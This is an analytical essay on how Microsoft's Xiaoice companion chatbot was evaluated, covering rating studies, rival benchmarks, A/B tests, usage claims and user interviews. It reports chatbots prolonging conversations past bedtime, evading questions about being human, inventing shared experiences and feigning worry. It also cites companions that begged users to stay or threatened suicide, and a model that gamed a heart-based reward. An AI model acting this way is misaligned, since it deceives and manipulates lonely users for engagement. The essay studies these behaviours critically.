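| Replies rated 2 | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.3% |
| Replies rated 1 | 42.9% | 27.3% | 44.6% |
| Replies rated 0 | 35.0% | 66.6% | 23.1% |
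| Average rating | 0.87 | 0.40 | 1.09 |

The neural generator did badly on its own, and raters gave two in three of its replies a 0. Adding it to retrieval still cut the share of zeros by about a third. This was possible because the ranker could discard most of the generator's replies and use one when the search had found nothing suitable.

The rise in the top rating is harder to explain. For each message, the hybrid had to send either a retrieved reply or a generated one. If it had earned a 2 on every message where either of the other systems did, it would have reached at most 22.1 + 6.1 = 28.2%, but Microsoft reports 32.3%. The system's random draw probably doesn't explain the gap, since luck should even out over thousands of messages. Microsoft may have set a stricter threshold for the hybrid, which had more candidates to choose from, or the judges may have rated it more generously. Zhou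 and colleagues do not report how often the judges agreed, or whether they knew which system had produced a reply. The hybrid was probably the best of the three, since a live test also favoured adding more sources, but the size of its lead is less certain.

Even the hybrid got a 0 for 23.1% of its replies. Microsoft defined a 0 as a reply likely to end the conversation. If every such reply had done so, conversations would have averaged about 4.3 turns (1/0.231), but Microsoft reported an average of 23 for Xiaoice. The live system differed slightly from the one tested, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Users must often have continued after replies that the judges expected to end the conversation. At the hybrid's rate, a 23-turn conversation would contain about five such replies.

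Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage, the number of different acceptable replies (those rated 1 or 2) that a system could produce for a given message. The neural generator raised coverage by 20% compared with retrieval from the paired database alone, and the lecture and news sentences raised it by 10%. Such gains make a chatbot less repetitive, but they don't show how many messages went from having no acceptable reply to having one, which would matter more to a user with an unusual problem.

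### Two tests without human judges

Zhou and colleagues' evidence for two other parts of the system comes from software that scored each part's output by comparing it with text people had written. Neither test involved the finished Xiaoice.

The first concerned the persona model on which Microsoft based Xiaoice's neural generator. Researchers trained and tested it on 69,565 turns of dialogue from the American comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, spoken by 13 main characters. They measured its perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the words that actually come next:

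$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model assigned to the $t$-th word of the real script, and $N$ is the number of words. A model that assigned every correct word a probability of 1/25 would have a perplexity of 25, so lower is better. The persona model scored 25.0, against 27.3 for an ordinary network. It also scored higher on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a reply shares with the real line, with 1.9% against 1.6%. Zhou and colleagues report this difference of 0.3 percentage points as an improvement of 18.8%.

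The persona model adapted its replies to the characters in the scene. When Emily asked "Do you love me?", it answered "Of course, I love you, Emily". When Ross asked Rachel the same question, the reply included a stage direction in which she kissed him.

Adiwardana and colleagues found that versions of Google's Meena with lower perplexity also got better ratings from people, so perplexity can be a useful guide to quality. But the persona model's lower perplexity is little evidence that Xiaoice could comfort its users. The persona model improved because it had information about which of 13 sitcom characters was speaking, and to whom. Xiaoice always spoke as the same character, in Chinese, to strangers whom the system described with labels such as "sad" or "25".

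The second test compared a prototype of the picture-commenting skill with four systems designed to describe pictures. Zhou and colleagues took the results from an unpublished report. On a test set of 5,000 pairs of pictures and comments, the prototype scored highest on all five measures of similarity to the stored comments. Its BLEU score, for instance, was 4.53%, compared with 3.43% for the best of the other systems.

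The prototype was likely to win because the reference texts were comments, while the other systems wrote descriptions such as "a big mountain with green tree and grass". Xiaoice's users had often followed up all the reference comments, so the test rewarded a system for writing like Xiaoice's most successful comments. It gave no credit for different comments that users might have liked just as much, and it didn't show whether anyone liked the new comments. For a landscape, the prototype wrote "it is a beautiful place to travel", which is friendlier than a list of what's in the scene but would suit most landscapes.

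Zhou and colleagues write that a low similarity score does not necessarily mean a reply is poor, because a message can have many good replies. They say the most reliable evaluation is to release a chatbot and monitor what users do.

### Google's comparison

The best-known outside test of Xiaoice comes from the Meena paper. Twenty-nine volunteers from Google, all native Mandarin speakers, held 119 conversations with it on Weibo. They opened with a greeting and could then talk about anything. Five paid workers then read each of Xiaoice's 1,173 replies in context and decided by majority vote whether it was sensible, meaning completely reasonable in the conversation. If it was, they also decided whether it was specific. "That's nice", for example, is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but not a specific one, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. Any reply judged not sensible automatically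 counted as not specific.

Xiaoice came last among the chatbots tested:

| Speaker | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| Xiaoice | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Mitsuku had five times won the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots, although Google tested a different version. DialoGPT was a neural network that Microsoft had trained on Reddit comments. Meena averaged 79%.

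As a check, four Google volunteers who had not seen these results labelled 25 of the Xiaoice conversations. They rated 53% of the replies sensible and 19% specific, an average of 36%, which was slightly higher than the paid workers' score. The low score was therefore not just the result of careless work by the paid workers.

Xiaoice's replies were often vague even when they made sense. About 38% of its sensible replies were also specific, compared with 56% for Mitsuku and 77% for humans.

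Xiaoice's makers said that the version running on Weibo was limited, and the test conditions put it at a further disadvantage. Most of the volunteers shared one Weibo account, so Xiaoice was building a single profile from many people. They also had no clear way to erase its memory of the previous conversation. The Xiaoice team advised waiting at least an hour between volunteers, but Adiwardana and colleagues admit that they may sometimes have waited less. If Xiaoice carried one volunteer's topic over to the next, it would have produced odd replies even if its ranker worked well. We cannot tell from the published scores how much of the gap this explains.

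The scoring also favours a kind of caution that Xiaoice's designers had rejected. Adiwardana and colleagues made a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, for an average of 35%. Hardly anyone would choose this program as a companion, but its average was higher than the 31% Xiaoice scored in free conversation. The two figures come from different kinds of test.

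### Baidu's comparisons

Baidu, the Chinese search company, compared Xiaoice with its own chatbots twice. In *PLATO-2*, Bao, He and colleagues (2020) collected conversations with Xiaoice on Weibo. The conversations covered 50 everyday topics, such as travel and films, and each lasted 7 to 14 rounds. Three paid workers scored them from 0 to 2 on four qualities, and a majority vote decided the final score.

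Xiaoice averaged 0.87 for coherence and 0.82 for informativeness, about half the scores of Baidu's PLATO-2 (1.74 and 1.68). For engagingness, meaning whether the worker would like a long conversation with the speaker, Xiaoice scored 0.56 and PLATO-2 scored 1.60. The widest gap was in humanness, where Xiaoice scored 0.26 and PLATO-2 scored 1.48. Xiaoice used a more varied vocabulary, though, which Bao and colleagues suggest was because it retrieved replies that people had written.

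A year later, Bao, He and colleagues (2021), in *PLATO-XL*, added three other commercial Chinese chatbots. Baidu's own annotation staff held the conversations, on 20 topics, and paid workers scored them:

| Chatbot | Coherence | Informativeness | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Tmall Genie | 1.36 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| Turing Robot | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Xiao AI | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
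| PLATO-XL | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.95 |

Xiaoice was also the least consistent, even though its designers emphasized a stable character. About 12% of its replies contradicted themselves or something earlier in the conversation, compared with about 5% for each of the other three commercial chatbots.

Xiaoice scored higher in the 2021 test than in the 2020 test, but the topics and probably the judges had changed, so this is weak evidence that it had improved. The samples were also small. All the engagingness scores in the 2021 test are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if each chatbot had one conversation on each of 20 topics.

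Google, Baidu and Microsoft each had a reason to want their own system to do well. But Google and Baidu, using different judges and questions, both found that Xiaoice's replies often didn't make sense, and Microsoft's own judges gave its hybrid a 0 for nearly one reply in four. The three percentages are not directly comparable, because "completely reasonable" is a stricter standard than a 1 on Microsoft's scale.

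These scores are all for versions of Xiaoice from about 2018 to 2021, and the systems that beat it are also old now. PLATO-XL already scored close to the top of Baidu's scale, and *ChatPLUG* (2023), a paper on a later Chinese system, reports longer and more varied replies than PLATO-XL's. These results can't be used to judge companions that use today's large language models.

### Warm replies that made little sense

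Google's volunteers reported that Xiaoice showed empathy and personality, although its replies were often generic and did not always make sense. They found that the generic replies had a "fun personality", even when they had little to do with the conversation.

Adiwardana and colleagues print ten of the Xiaoice conversations, which they picked at random after removing a few sensitive ones. In one, Xiaoice tells a volunteer that it cares most about whether they are happy. The volunteer says they are happy to be chatting with it. Xiaoice proposes a contest, first of strength, then of talent, then of mathematics. When the volunteer asks for a maths problem, Xiaoice says it is now a singer, and when they ask for a song, it says it has a sore throat.

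The conversation doesn't make sense, but the character is recognisable throughout as affectionate, boastful and full of excuses. This is partly because Microsoft had filtered the stored replies for tone and character in advance, so almost any reply the system picked would sound like the same cheerful girl. Whether that reply answered the message depended on the rewriting, search and ranking all working correctly. In another of the ten conversations, a volunteer asks how many hotpot restaurants there are in New York, and Xiaoice replies that it likes a certain Chinese hotpot chain too. The reply is friendly and would have suited someone who had just praised the chain, but it doesn't answer the question.

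Warm remarks also need less context than informative ones. "What I care about most is whether you're happy" makes sense after nearly any message, unlike the number of restaurants in New York, which makes sense only when someone has asked for it.

Users may help keep a conversation going by treating a reply that makes no sense as teasing. Zhou and colleagues print a chat of more than thirty turns to show how Xiaoice wins a user's trust with humour and empathy. At one point the user says that they don't want to dream about a certain man, and Xiaoice replies that this means their boyfriend has a solid career. Later the user says, "I think I am falling in love with you." Xiaoice promises not to tell anyone that the user asked this question, though the user hadn't asked one. The user thanks it and carries on. Xiaoice's playful teenage character makes such replies easier to excuse than they would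 be from a bank's chatbot.

Baidu's 2021 scores slightly support treating coherence and engagingness as separate qualities. Tmall Genie, an assistant on Alibaba's smart speakers, was rated more coherent than Xiaoice but less engaging. However, the difference in engagingness was only seven points in total over 20 conversations with each, and staff had to speak to Tmall Genie aloud, which Xiaoice did not require. Xiao AI, Xiaomi's voice assistant, scored higher than Xiaoice on both measures, so a more coherent chatbot was not necessarily less engaging.

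### Short chats and long relationships

Microsoft built Xiaoice for relationships lasting months, but none of these tests covered more than a single conversation at a time. Microsoft's judges rated individual replies. Google's volunteers held about four conversations each. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that chats of 14 to 28 turns may give too much weight to greetings and goodbyes and be too short to test long-term memory. They also list empathy among the qualities their measure omits.

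Zhou and colleagues print extracts from one user's chats with Xiaoice over about two months. He spends the first session finding out what it can do. By the twentieth he is asking it what kind of boys girls like, and by the seventy-first he is telling it that a woman has turned him down. The researchers chose him as an example of success, and he may be unusual. But if users usually take that long to become attached, testers who had only just started using Xiaoice, through a shared account, had little chance of doing so.

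The people who scored the conversations had also not taken part in them. A paid worker reading a stranger's chat can judge whether a reply follows from the message, but is less able to judge whether receiving it comforted the user. None of the tests asked the people who had been chatting how they felt afterwards.

Short tests can also make a companion seem better than it is, because they give it few chances to repeat a joke, contradict something it said weeks ago or forget what matters to the user. If a user told Xiaoice in March that their mother had died, and in May it asked what they were buying her for her birthday, none of these tests would have caught the mistake.

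## Live experiments and usage figures

Microsoft could also change Xiaoice for some of its users and watch what they did. Zhou and colleagues report four such A/B tests, which mainly measured CPS (the average number of turns in a session) and the number of active users. They also give both figures for each generation of the chatbot from 2014 to 2018.

### Four A/B tests

| Change tested | Period | Reported result |
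|---|---|---|
| Topic manager | One month | Core Chat's CPS rose by 0.5 |
| Neural generator plus lecture and news sentences | Two weeks | Core Chat's CPS rose by 0.5 |
| Comments on pictures | Not given | CPS doubled in conversations with pictures |
| Empathy module, on Weibo | Three months | No significant change in CPS; active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million |

A rise of 0.5 is one extra turn in every two conversations. Zhou and colleagues don't give Core Chat's starting average, but if it was near Xiaoice's overall 23, each gain was about 2%. A company with millions of users can detect a difference that small, so the gains may well be real. But they don't give margins of error or numbers of users, and the test lasted two weeks, while they say they usually average CPS over one to six months. The test also added the neural generator and the lecture and news sentences at the same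 time, so it can't separate their effects.

The result for pictures appears much larger, but the paper doesn't describe how Xiaoice responded to pictures without the skill. If it answered a holiday photograph with a stock reply, almost any relevant remark would have been an improvement. The result also covers only conversations with pictures. If those were one in 50, and their length doubled from 23 turns to 46, the average across all conversations would rise by about half a turn.

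The empathy module made no significant difference to session length, but the number of active users on Weibo rose tenfold. Zhou and colleagues treat this rise as confirmation that the module works. However, they calculate it by comparing user counts on two dates, and they give no count for a group without the module.

New users normally subscribe before they talk to Xiaoice, so the module could have attracted them only indirectly, such as through friends' recommendations or replies that other people could read on Weibo. Microsoft released it in July 2018 with the rest of the sixth generation, and the other new features or any launch publicity could also have brought people in. The starting figure is also odd, because Xiaoice already had more than 400,000 Weibo followers in 2014. If "active" meant "subscribed" here, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the account hardly grew in four years and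 then grew tenfold in three months. Probably something besides the module changed, or this count used another definition.

The module may still have made people come back more often without changing the length of each session. Microsoft could have checked this by comparing the number of sessions per user in the two groups. The module was meant to supply empathy, but it made no detectable difference to CPS, Microsoft's own measure of emotional engagement. Either the module did little for users or CPS measures empathy poorly, and Microsoft's case holds only if neither is true.

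### Six generations

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users | Some of the additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Retrieval of stored replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Answers from Bing, more platforms |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Pictures and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Music and film chat, real-time vision |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural generator, full-duplex voice |
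| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy models, control of smart devices |

CPS had reached 23 by the fourth generation, a year before the neural generator and two years before the empathy models. Most of the rise came between the second and third generations, when Core Chat still relied on retrieval. That increase of 12 turns is 24 times the gain in either Core Chat test. Pictures and voice, or the growing store of past conversations, may explain part of it. Part of it could also come from a change in users, if people who had only been curious stopped using Xiaoice.

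Zhou and colleagues say the average stayed flat after 2016 because Xiaoice gained more practical skills. Someone who asks Xiaoice to dim the lights wants a short exchange, so such requests lower the average. Zhou and colleagues credit the empathy models with still keeping it at 23 turns per session. This is possible. If a tenth of sessions became quick requests averaging 3 turns, the rest would have to average about 25 turns to keep the overall figure at 23, and the table would not show the two-turn improvement in ordinary conversation.

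Microsoft could have tested this explanation by publishing Core Chat's CPS for each generation. It evidently measured Core Chat's CPS, since two of the A/B tests use it. The explanation also doesn't account for the Weibo result. In a proper A/B test, both groups would have had the same practical skills, so short requests should have lowered both averages equally and left any benefit from the empathy module visible.

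The paper also says that the sixth generation's improvements, especially the empathy models, helped raise the number of active users from 500 million to 660 million. But it dates the 660 million figure to July 2018, the month Microsoft released those models, so nearly all of the 160 million additional users must have joined before the models could have affected them.

### How many people, and how much talk

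In January 2018, Shum and colleagues wrote that Xiaoice had "more than 100 million unique users worldwide". The table lists 500 million active users for the generation launched five months earlier. Both figures can be right if they measure different things. Someone who subscribed on several of Xiaoice's 40 platforms might be counted several times as a subscriber but once as a unique user, and many subscribers may never have sent a message. Another figure, 150 million, is for China alone.

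Li Di, as chief executive of the Xiaoice company, claimed that Xiaoice accounted for 60% of all conversation between people and AI in the world. Calculating that share would require knowing how much people talked to every other company's systems. Those companies do not generally publish such totals, so the figure is best treated as a sales claim.

The amount of conversation seems to have grown far more slowly than the number of users. Zhou and colleagues report more than 10 billion "conversations" by August 2015 and more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies by May 2018. These figures are compatible only if each "conversation" is one such pair, which would mean roughly 670 million pairs a month in the first 15 months and 610 million a month in the next 33. During the second period, the number of active users rose from 20 million to more than 500 million. The figures are rounded minimums,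 and Microsoft may not have stored every pair, so monthly conversation may have grown somewhat, but it is unlikely to have grown 25-fold, as the number of active users did.

Thirty billion turns over four years is an average of about 45 turns for each of 660 million users, or two sessions of average length. With the 100 million unique users that Shum and colleagues report, the average is about 300 turns, or 13 sessions. Some people clearly talked to Xiaoice far more than this, which means many others hardly talked to it.

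### Humans, Alexa and a conversation of 29 hours

Zhou and colleagues write that Xiaoice's average of 23 turns is significantly higher than the averages for human conversations (9) and Amazon's latest Alexa systems (14.6). They take the human figure from "our user study" and give no further details. That figure would depend on whether the people in the study were friends or strangers, and whether they were chatting or arranging something. If two friends settle on a restaurant in five messages and then talk for three hours over dinner, this measure counts only the five messages.

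The Alexa figure comes from *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018). It is an average for chatbots that eight university teams built for a contest, the Alexa Prize, not a figure for Alexa's ordinary service. A user said "Alexa, let's chat", and Amazon connected them to one of the chatbots without naming it. The median conversation lasted 2 minutes and 18 seconds. Users had to speak, and the chatbots had to handle speech recognition errors. Xiaoice's users mostly typed, and could return to a character they already knew and liked.

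Amazon also banned games and quizzes from the contest in 2018, the year of the 14.6 figure. In 2017, the average number of turns had spiked twice when teams introduced them to get higher ratings and longer conversations, and Amazon had told the teams to remove them. The ban makes the comparison uneven, because Xiaoice's skills included games such as tongue twisters, which could lengthen its conversations.

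Microsoft's papers also list record sessions. The longest, in China, had 7,151 turns and lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, an average of about four turns a minute. The longest session with Rinna, the Japanese version, had 2,418 turns in just over 17 hours, and the longest with Zo, the American version, had 2,791 turns in just under 24 hours. One voice conversation lasted six hours and covered 53 topics.

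Zhou and colleagues say they checked carefully with the users that no other bot was involved in the 7,151-turn session. They don't say how they checked, or whether one person did all the typing. Several friends could have shared it to set a record, for instance. If it was one person, they went without any real sleep, which is poor evidence of the chatbot's value to them. Microsoft says it set a 30-minute timeout for the sake of users' health. The record has almost no effect on the average, since adding one such session to a million sessions of 23 turns would raise the mean by about 0.007 turns.

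### What better figures look like

To find out whether Xiaoice formed lasting relationships, researchers would need to know how many new users were still talking to it after a month or a year, and the distribution of session lengths as well as the average. They would need a control group to attribute a change in any figure to a new feature, and researchers outside the company would need access to the logs to check the results. Intimate conversations are difficult to share safely, but Microsoft could have published retention rates and distributions without revealing anyone's messages.

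The chatbot company Chai Research did much of this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The company published a distribution of conversation lengths, released anonymised data, and followed separate groups of new users for 30 days. One group used a chatbot without a ranker. The others used the same chatbot with one of three rankers, each of which scored possible replies by predicting something different about the user:

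| What the ranker predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Each change is relative to the group without a ranker, and the margins of error for retention are about 4.5 percentage points. All three rankers improved both conversation length and retention, so the two can improve together. But the ranker that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, while the second ranker barely affected length and improved retention twice as much. Chai would therefore have picked the worst ranker for retention if it had judged them by length alone, as Microsoft mostly judged Xiaoice.

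### Does a longer conversation mean a more satisfied user?

Retention is still a measure of use, and people can return to something that does them little good. A more direct check is to compare the length of conversations with users' ratings, as *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) did for 15 chatbots from the Alexa Prize. Chatbots with longer conversations tended to get better ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.575, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. The average number of turns a chatbot could sustain on one topic was a better guide to its ratings. Its rate of incorrect or inappropriate replies was also a better guide, with more such replies tending to go with lower ratings (a correlation of -0.707).

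*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that none of the automatic measures in earlier research matched users' ratings better than the number of turns, though some of its own new measures did. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) says that people may take extra turns because a chatbot has misunderstood them, but describes the effect as negligible in its sample. CPS was therefore a reasonable choice for Microsoft at the time as a rough way to compare whole chatbots, but inferring that any change that adds turns makes users happier would require stronger evidence.

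The relationship also seems to weaken in longer conversations. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* reports that users' ratings of a Stanford chatbot rose with conversation length and then fell, and suggests that the chatbot ran out of new material and people got bored. *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024) describes a test in which researchers set the number of turns, using a GPT-4 chatbot on the workplace messaging service Slack. Paid raters found the conversations more helpful as the number of turns rose, but less so when it reached seven. The paper concludes that the best length varied unpredictably by topic, and that a chatbot asking poor questions might need more turns to be useful. The figure of seven doesn't carry over to Xiaoice, because people want different things from a companion, but a companion can also take more turns than a better one would to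 understand the user.

Among users of Zo, which Microsoft built on Xiaoice's technology, session length was a poor guide to why someone was talking. For *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, judges read the complete logs of 2,000 users and sorted the users by motive. People looking for companionship averaged 18.5 exchanges per session, and trolls, who were mostly trying to make Zo say something offensive, averaged 18.9, so the two groups would have had almost the same CPS. Companionship-seekers did come back more, with 8.8 sessions each against 4.7 for trolls. Some users who only swore at Zo kept going whether or not it replied.

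The Zo study also gives no support to Microsoft's belief that practical skills and games strengthen the bond with users in the long run. Zo's creative team shared that belief and released a new skill every week. But users who came mainly for skills had the shortest sessions, at 7.5 exchanges, and the fewest sessions, at 3.3 per user. Other users were sometimes annoyed when they set off a skill by accident. The skills did not necessarily put anyone off, since people who didn't much like talking to Zo may have turned to its games instead.

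### Training on engagement and approval

Developers still judge social chatbots largely by how much people use them. *PaRT* (2025) describes a chatbot that starts conversations and changes the subject by itself, and its main measure was average time spent talking. Over seven days this rose 22%, from 297 seconds to 362. At Meta, Nie and colleagues ran seven-day A/B tests of eight new versions of the model behind the company's chat characters. Seven versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, Meta's terms for its two groups of usage measures. These tests had proper control groups, an improvement on Xiaoice's table of generations. But a week is too short to show whether people would be glad a year later that they had used the chatbots more.

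Even engagement is difficult to predict. Also at Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, forecast the results of live tests using a model trained to predict engagement in individual sessions. Its raw scores pointed in the wrong direction for 31 of 113 comparisons. After the researchers calibrated the scores against earlier live tests, none of the forecasts pointed in the wrong direction. The calibrated forecasts are useful for choosing what to test next, but the target is still how much people use the product.

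A developer can instead train a chatbot on signs of approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant partly to write replies that users would mark with a heart. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the original, and a version with a third of that weight got 9.7% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly. Both versions also scored lower than the original for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further in the version with more weight on hearts. When the researchers trained the model too strongly to get hearts, it learned to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

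That failure makes sense, because users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly. Rewarding hearts therefore encourages kind goodbyes. Chai's first ranker discouraged them, because its training data labelled the last reply in every conversation as a failure when the user did not continue. Microsoft's rating scale was closer to Chai's approach, since it gave the lowest mark to replies likely to end the conversation.

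*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of young adults' romantic experiences with AI companions, describes companions that started arguments, acted jealous and begged users to stay. One threatened suicide if the user ended the relationship. Such behaviour could add turns to a session even if users find it unpleasant. People may also keep using a companion that they no longer enjoy much. In a randomised trial described in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), users found an AI designed to seek a relationship less appealing over time but remained attached to it.

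Some of the messages that prolong conversations may also be misleading. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who used chatbots heavily. On average, the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These messages did not necessarily cause the extra length, because people who were already absorbed may have drawn them out of the chatbot. But a system that learns from conversation length would favour such messages either way.

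Xiaoice could be evasive about what it was, though its makers did not set out to deceive people about this. Zhou and colleagues print a user's first session, in which he asks whether it is human. It replies, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." When he then asks whether it is an AI chatbot, it answers, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". Answering "no" to the first question would have been more honest and would have given him one less reason to keep talking.

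## Emotional effects: users' accounts, surveys and trials of later chatbots

Microsoft claimed that Xiaoice benefited users as well as keeping them talking. According to Shum and colleagues, users reported that talking to Xiaoice made them more optimistic and gave them emotional support and a sense of belonging. In the Nautilus essay, Yongdong Wang proposed "making people happier" as a new goal for AI.

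Shum and colleagues don't say how many users gave this feedback, what Microsoft had asked them, or whether anyone reported feeling worse. People who write to a company about its chatbot tend to like it. If one in 10,000 of Xiaoice's 100 million users had sent a grateful message, Microsoft would have received 10,000 of them. Neither of Microsoft's papers reports measuring users' mood or loneliness before and after they used Xiaoice.

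The rest of the case consists of conversations that Microsoft's staff selected. One is the two-month series in which a user eventually tells Xiaoice that a woman has turned him down. Zhou and colleagues write that by then Xiaoice was his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. Xiaoice falsely tells him that someone turned it down that day too, then calls him smart, cute and handsome and says there is always a next time. The extracts show that he had become attached to Xiaoice. He may well have felt better too, but the extracts end without him saying so.

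In Wang's longest example, which is less comforting, a user says that a man they like has been ignoring them for days. Xiaoice advises ignoring him back. The user says a robot can't understand and calls it stupid. Xiaoice then gives the opinion that he is "not that into you", although it has almost no information about him. Wang reasonably offers the exchange as an example of realistic conversation, but it gives little support to the claim about happiness.

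### "But I am not sleepy yet"

Microsoft's fullest example of Xiaoice comforting a user is a 34-turn conversation that Zhou and colleagues print in Chinese and English. They write that the user had recently broken up with her boyfriend, and that Xiaoice "helped the user regain her confidence" and move forward with a positive attitude. This is probably the midnight chat that Shum and colleagues say left a tired woman feeling much better.

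The woman writes that waiting for a late train has worn her out, and says good night. Xiaoice answers, "But I am not sleepy yet." She admits that she isn't either. It then suggests that they both go to bed, and they say goodbye at the fourth turn.

She restarts the conversation by telling Xiaoice that she knows it is a robot but is glad it is there. It invites her to talk to it whenever she is unhappy. At the seventh turn she writes, "Seriously, good night", and it replies that it is almost time to say good morning. She sends a picture, and it asks whether she sometimes feels lonely. She answers that she is used to it (the Chinese is closer to "I've gone numb"). At the fourteenth turn she suggests again that it may be time for bed, and Xiaoice asks about something else she has just written. She leaves at the thirty-third turn.

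The user chose to come back after the first goodbye, and Xiaoice did tell her to go to sleep. But three times when she mentioned bedtime, its reply gave her a reason to stay.

The conversation offers less support for the account of her recovery. She never mentions a recent break-up in this session, although Zhou and colleagues say she does. She says she wants a boyfriend who understands her, that she has loved people both openly and secretly, and that she occasionally thinks about her first love. The researchers may have known about the break-up from an earlier session.

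She shows some signs of a better mood. She laughs at the twelfth and thirteenth turns and calls Xiaoice nice. When it tells her to pursue her dream, she says she will try. When she claims not to care about a man who doesn't notice her, Xiaoice replies, quite perceptively, that maybe she does care, and that it's all right. She asks it, apparently in fun, not to expose her.

Her last remark before leaving suggests the opposite. In the paper's translation, she says that it is sometimes worse to be a human than a chatbot. The Chinese (有时候人类还不如你一个机器人) begins with a sigh and is closer to "sometimes people aren't even as good as you, a robot". This may be the compliment that Shum and colleagues mention, but it is also a gloomy view of people, and an odd sign of regained confidence in someone who has been wishing for a boyfriend. The conversation supports the more modest conclusion that a lonely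 woman had company for half an hour in the middle of the night and seems to have enjoyed some of it.

### What users told reporters

Interviews are better evidence of how users felt, because reporters could ask them. In The New York Times' *For Sympathetic Ear, More Chinese Turn to Smartphone Program* (2015), Gao Yixin, a 24-year-old oil worker, said he chatted with Xiaoice when he was in a bad mood. Yang Zhenhua, a 30-year-old researcher, said people could talk to it "without fearing any consequences" and that it helped a lot to lighten the mood.

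The newspaper's reporter also tried Xiaoice and got a different impression. When the reporter wrote that work had been tough lately, Xiaoice replied that if work and love were going well, "you wouldn't get the chance to drink with people". When the reporter said they only wanted to talk to it, Xiaoice asked who they liked to talk to and added an emoji meaning "none of my business". Regular users may have learned to read such replies as teasing, while people who found them cold had presumably stopped using Xiaoice.

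Yang valued the lack of consequences, but it worried Sherry Turkle, a social scientist at MIT. She told the newspaper that children were learning that it is "safer to talk to a computer than to another human". Michelle Zhou, a former IBM researcher, thought that a chatbot might give people some personal space in a crowded society. She also said that friends of hers had used Xiaoice to persuade their parents that they were in a relationship.

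The most serious claim of benefit comes from Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men* (2020). A man from Hebei, whom the article calls Ming Xuan, has muscular atrophy in one leg. A woman he had met online ended their relationship after discovering his disability. At 22 he was close to killing himself and told Xiaoice so. It replied, "No matter what happens, I'll always be there." He went home to bed, and two years later he credited Xiaoice with saving his life.

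Ming is the best witness to what stopped him, so his account deserves weight. Suicidal crises often pass, and a sympathetic message at the right moment can matter a great deal, even from a program. But nobody can know what he would have done without Xiaoice's reply. At least as Sixth Tone quotes it, the reply would have suited almost any sad message, and it contained no question about his safety and no suggestion of anyone who could help. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that picked at random among acceptable replies, so someone else who sent the same words might have received a much worse one.

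Users of Replika, a later American companion app, have made similar claims. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* surveyed 1,006 students who used the app, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The researchers recruited students from the app's email list and required more than a month of use, so the survey missed anyone who had tried Replika in a crisis and given up on it.

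Another of Sixth Tone's interviewees, Liu Taolei, has brittle bone disease and began messaging Xiaoice at 16. They discussed poetry, politics, death and the meaning of life night after night. He called it his first love and the only "person" who had made him feel cared for. Once, when he had been quiet, it asked him to message when he was free and said it was "very worried". Xiaoice felt no worry, but to a lonely teenager the message was evidence that somebody had noticed his absence. It was also an effective way to bring back a user.

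A third user, who went by Orbiter, said that nobody else talked to him. Sixth Tone found the same loneliness and low self-esteem in the other users it contacted. These accounts don't show whether Xiaoice made them lonelier or less lonely, because lonely people were more likely to become devoted to it.

Changes to the chatbot could also hurt users who had become attached to it. After the company added a content filter that made Xiaoice "dumber", in Li Di's word, members of a fan group complained that it had damaged their relationships. One wrote that the company had used them as tools to make Xiaoice smart, and begged it not to take her away. Replika's users have reacted similarly. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a 2026 review, includes a Norwegian study in which 25 of them were interviewed over time. Updates and glitches destroyed their trust and led to grief and the end of some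 of the relationships.

Chen's 2021 report also describes two women who used the company's virtual boyfriends. Melissa, the human resources manager, said unloading her troubles relieved a lot of pressure. In Gaubert's *Meet Xiaoice, the AI chatbot lover*, which draws on the same interviews, she also says she can separate fact from fiction and has stopped waiting around for a man's reply and then sending him a hundred messages. If her account is accurate, the virtual boyfriend may have changed what she expected from real ones.

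Laura, a 20-year-old student, had a worse experience. She fell in love with her virtual boyfriend, longed for him at night and imagined a real person on the other end. When she raised her feelings or suggested meeting, the chatbot changed the subject, and it took her months to realise that her boyfriend was virtual. Changing the subject was one of Xiaoice's standard responses when it had no good reply, but Laura could easily have taken it for shyness.

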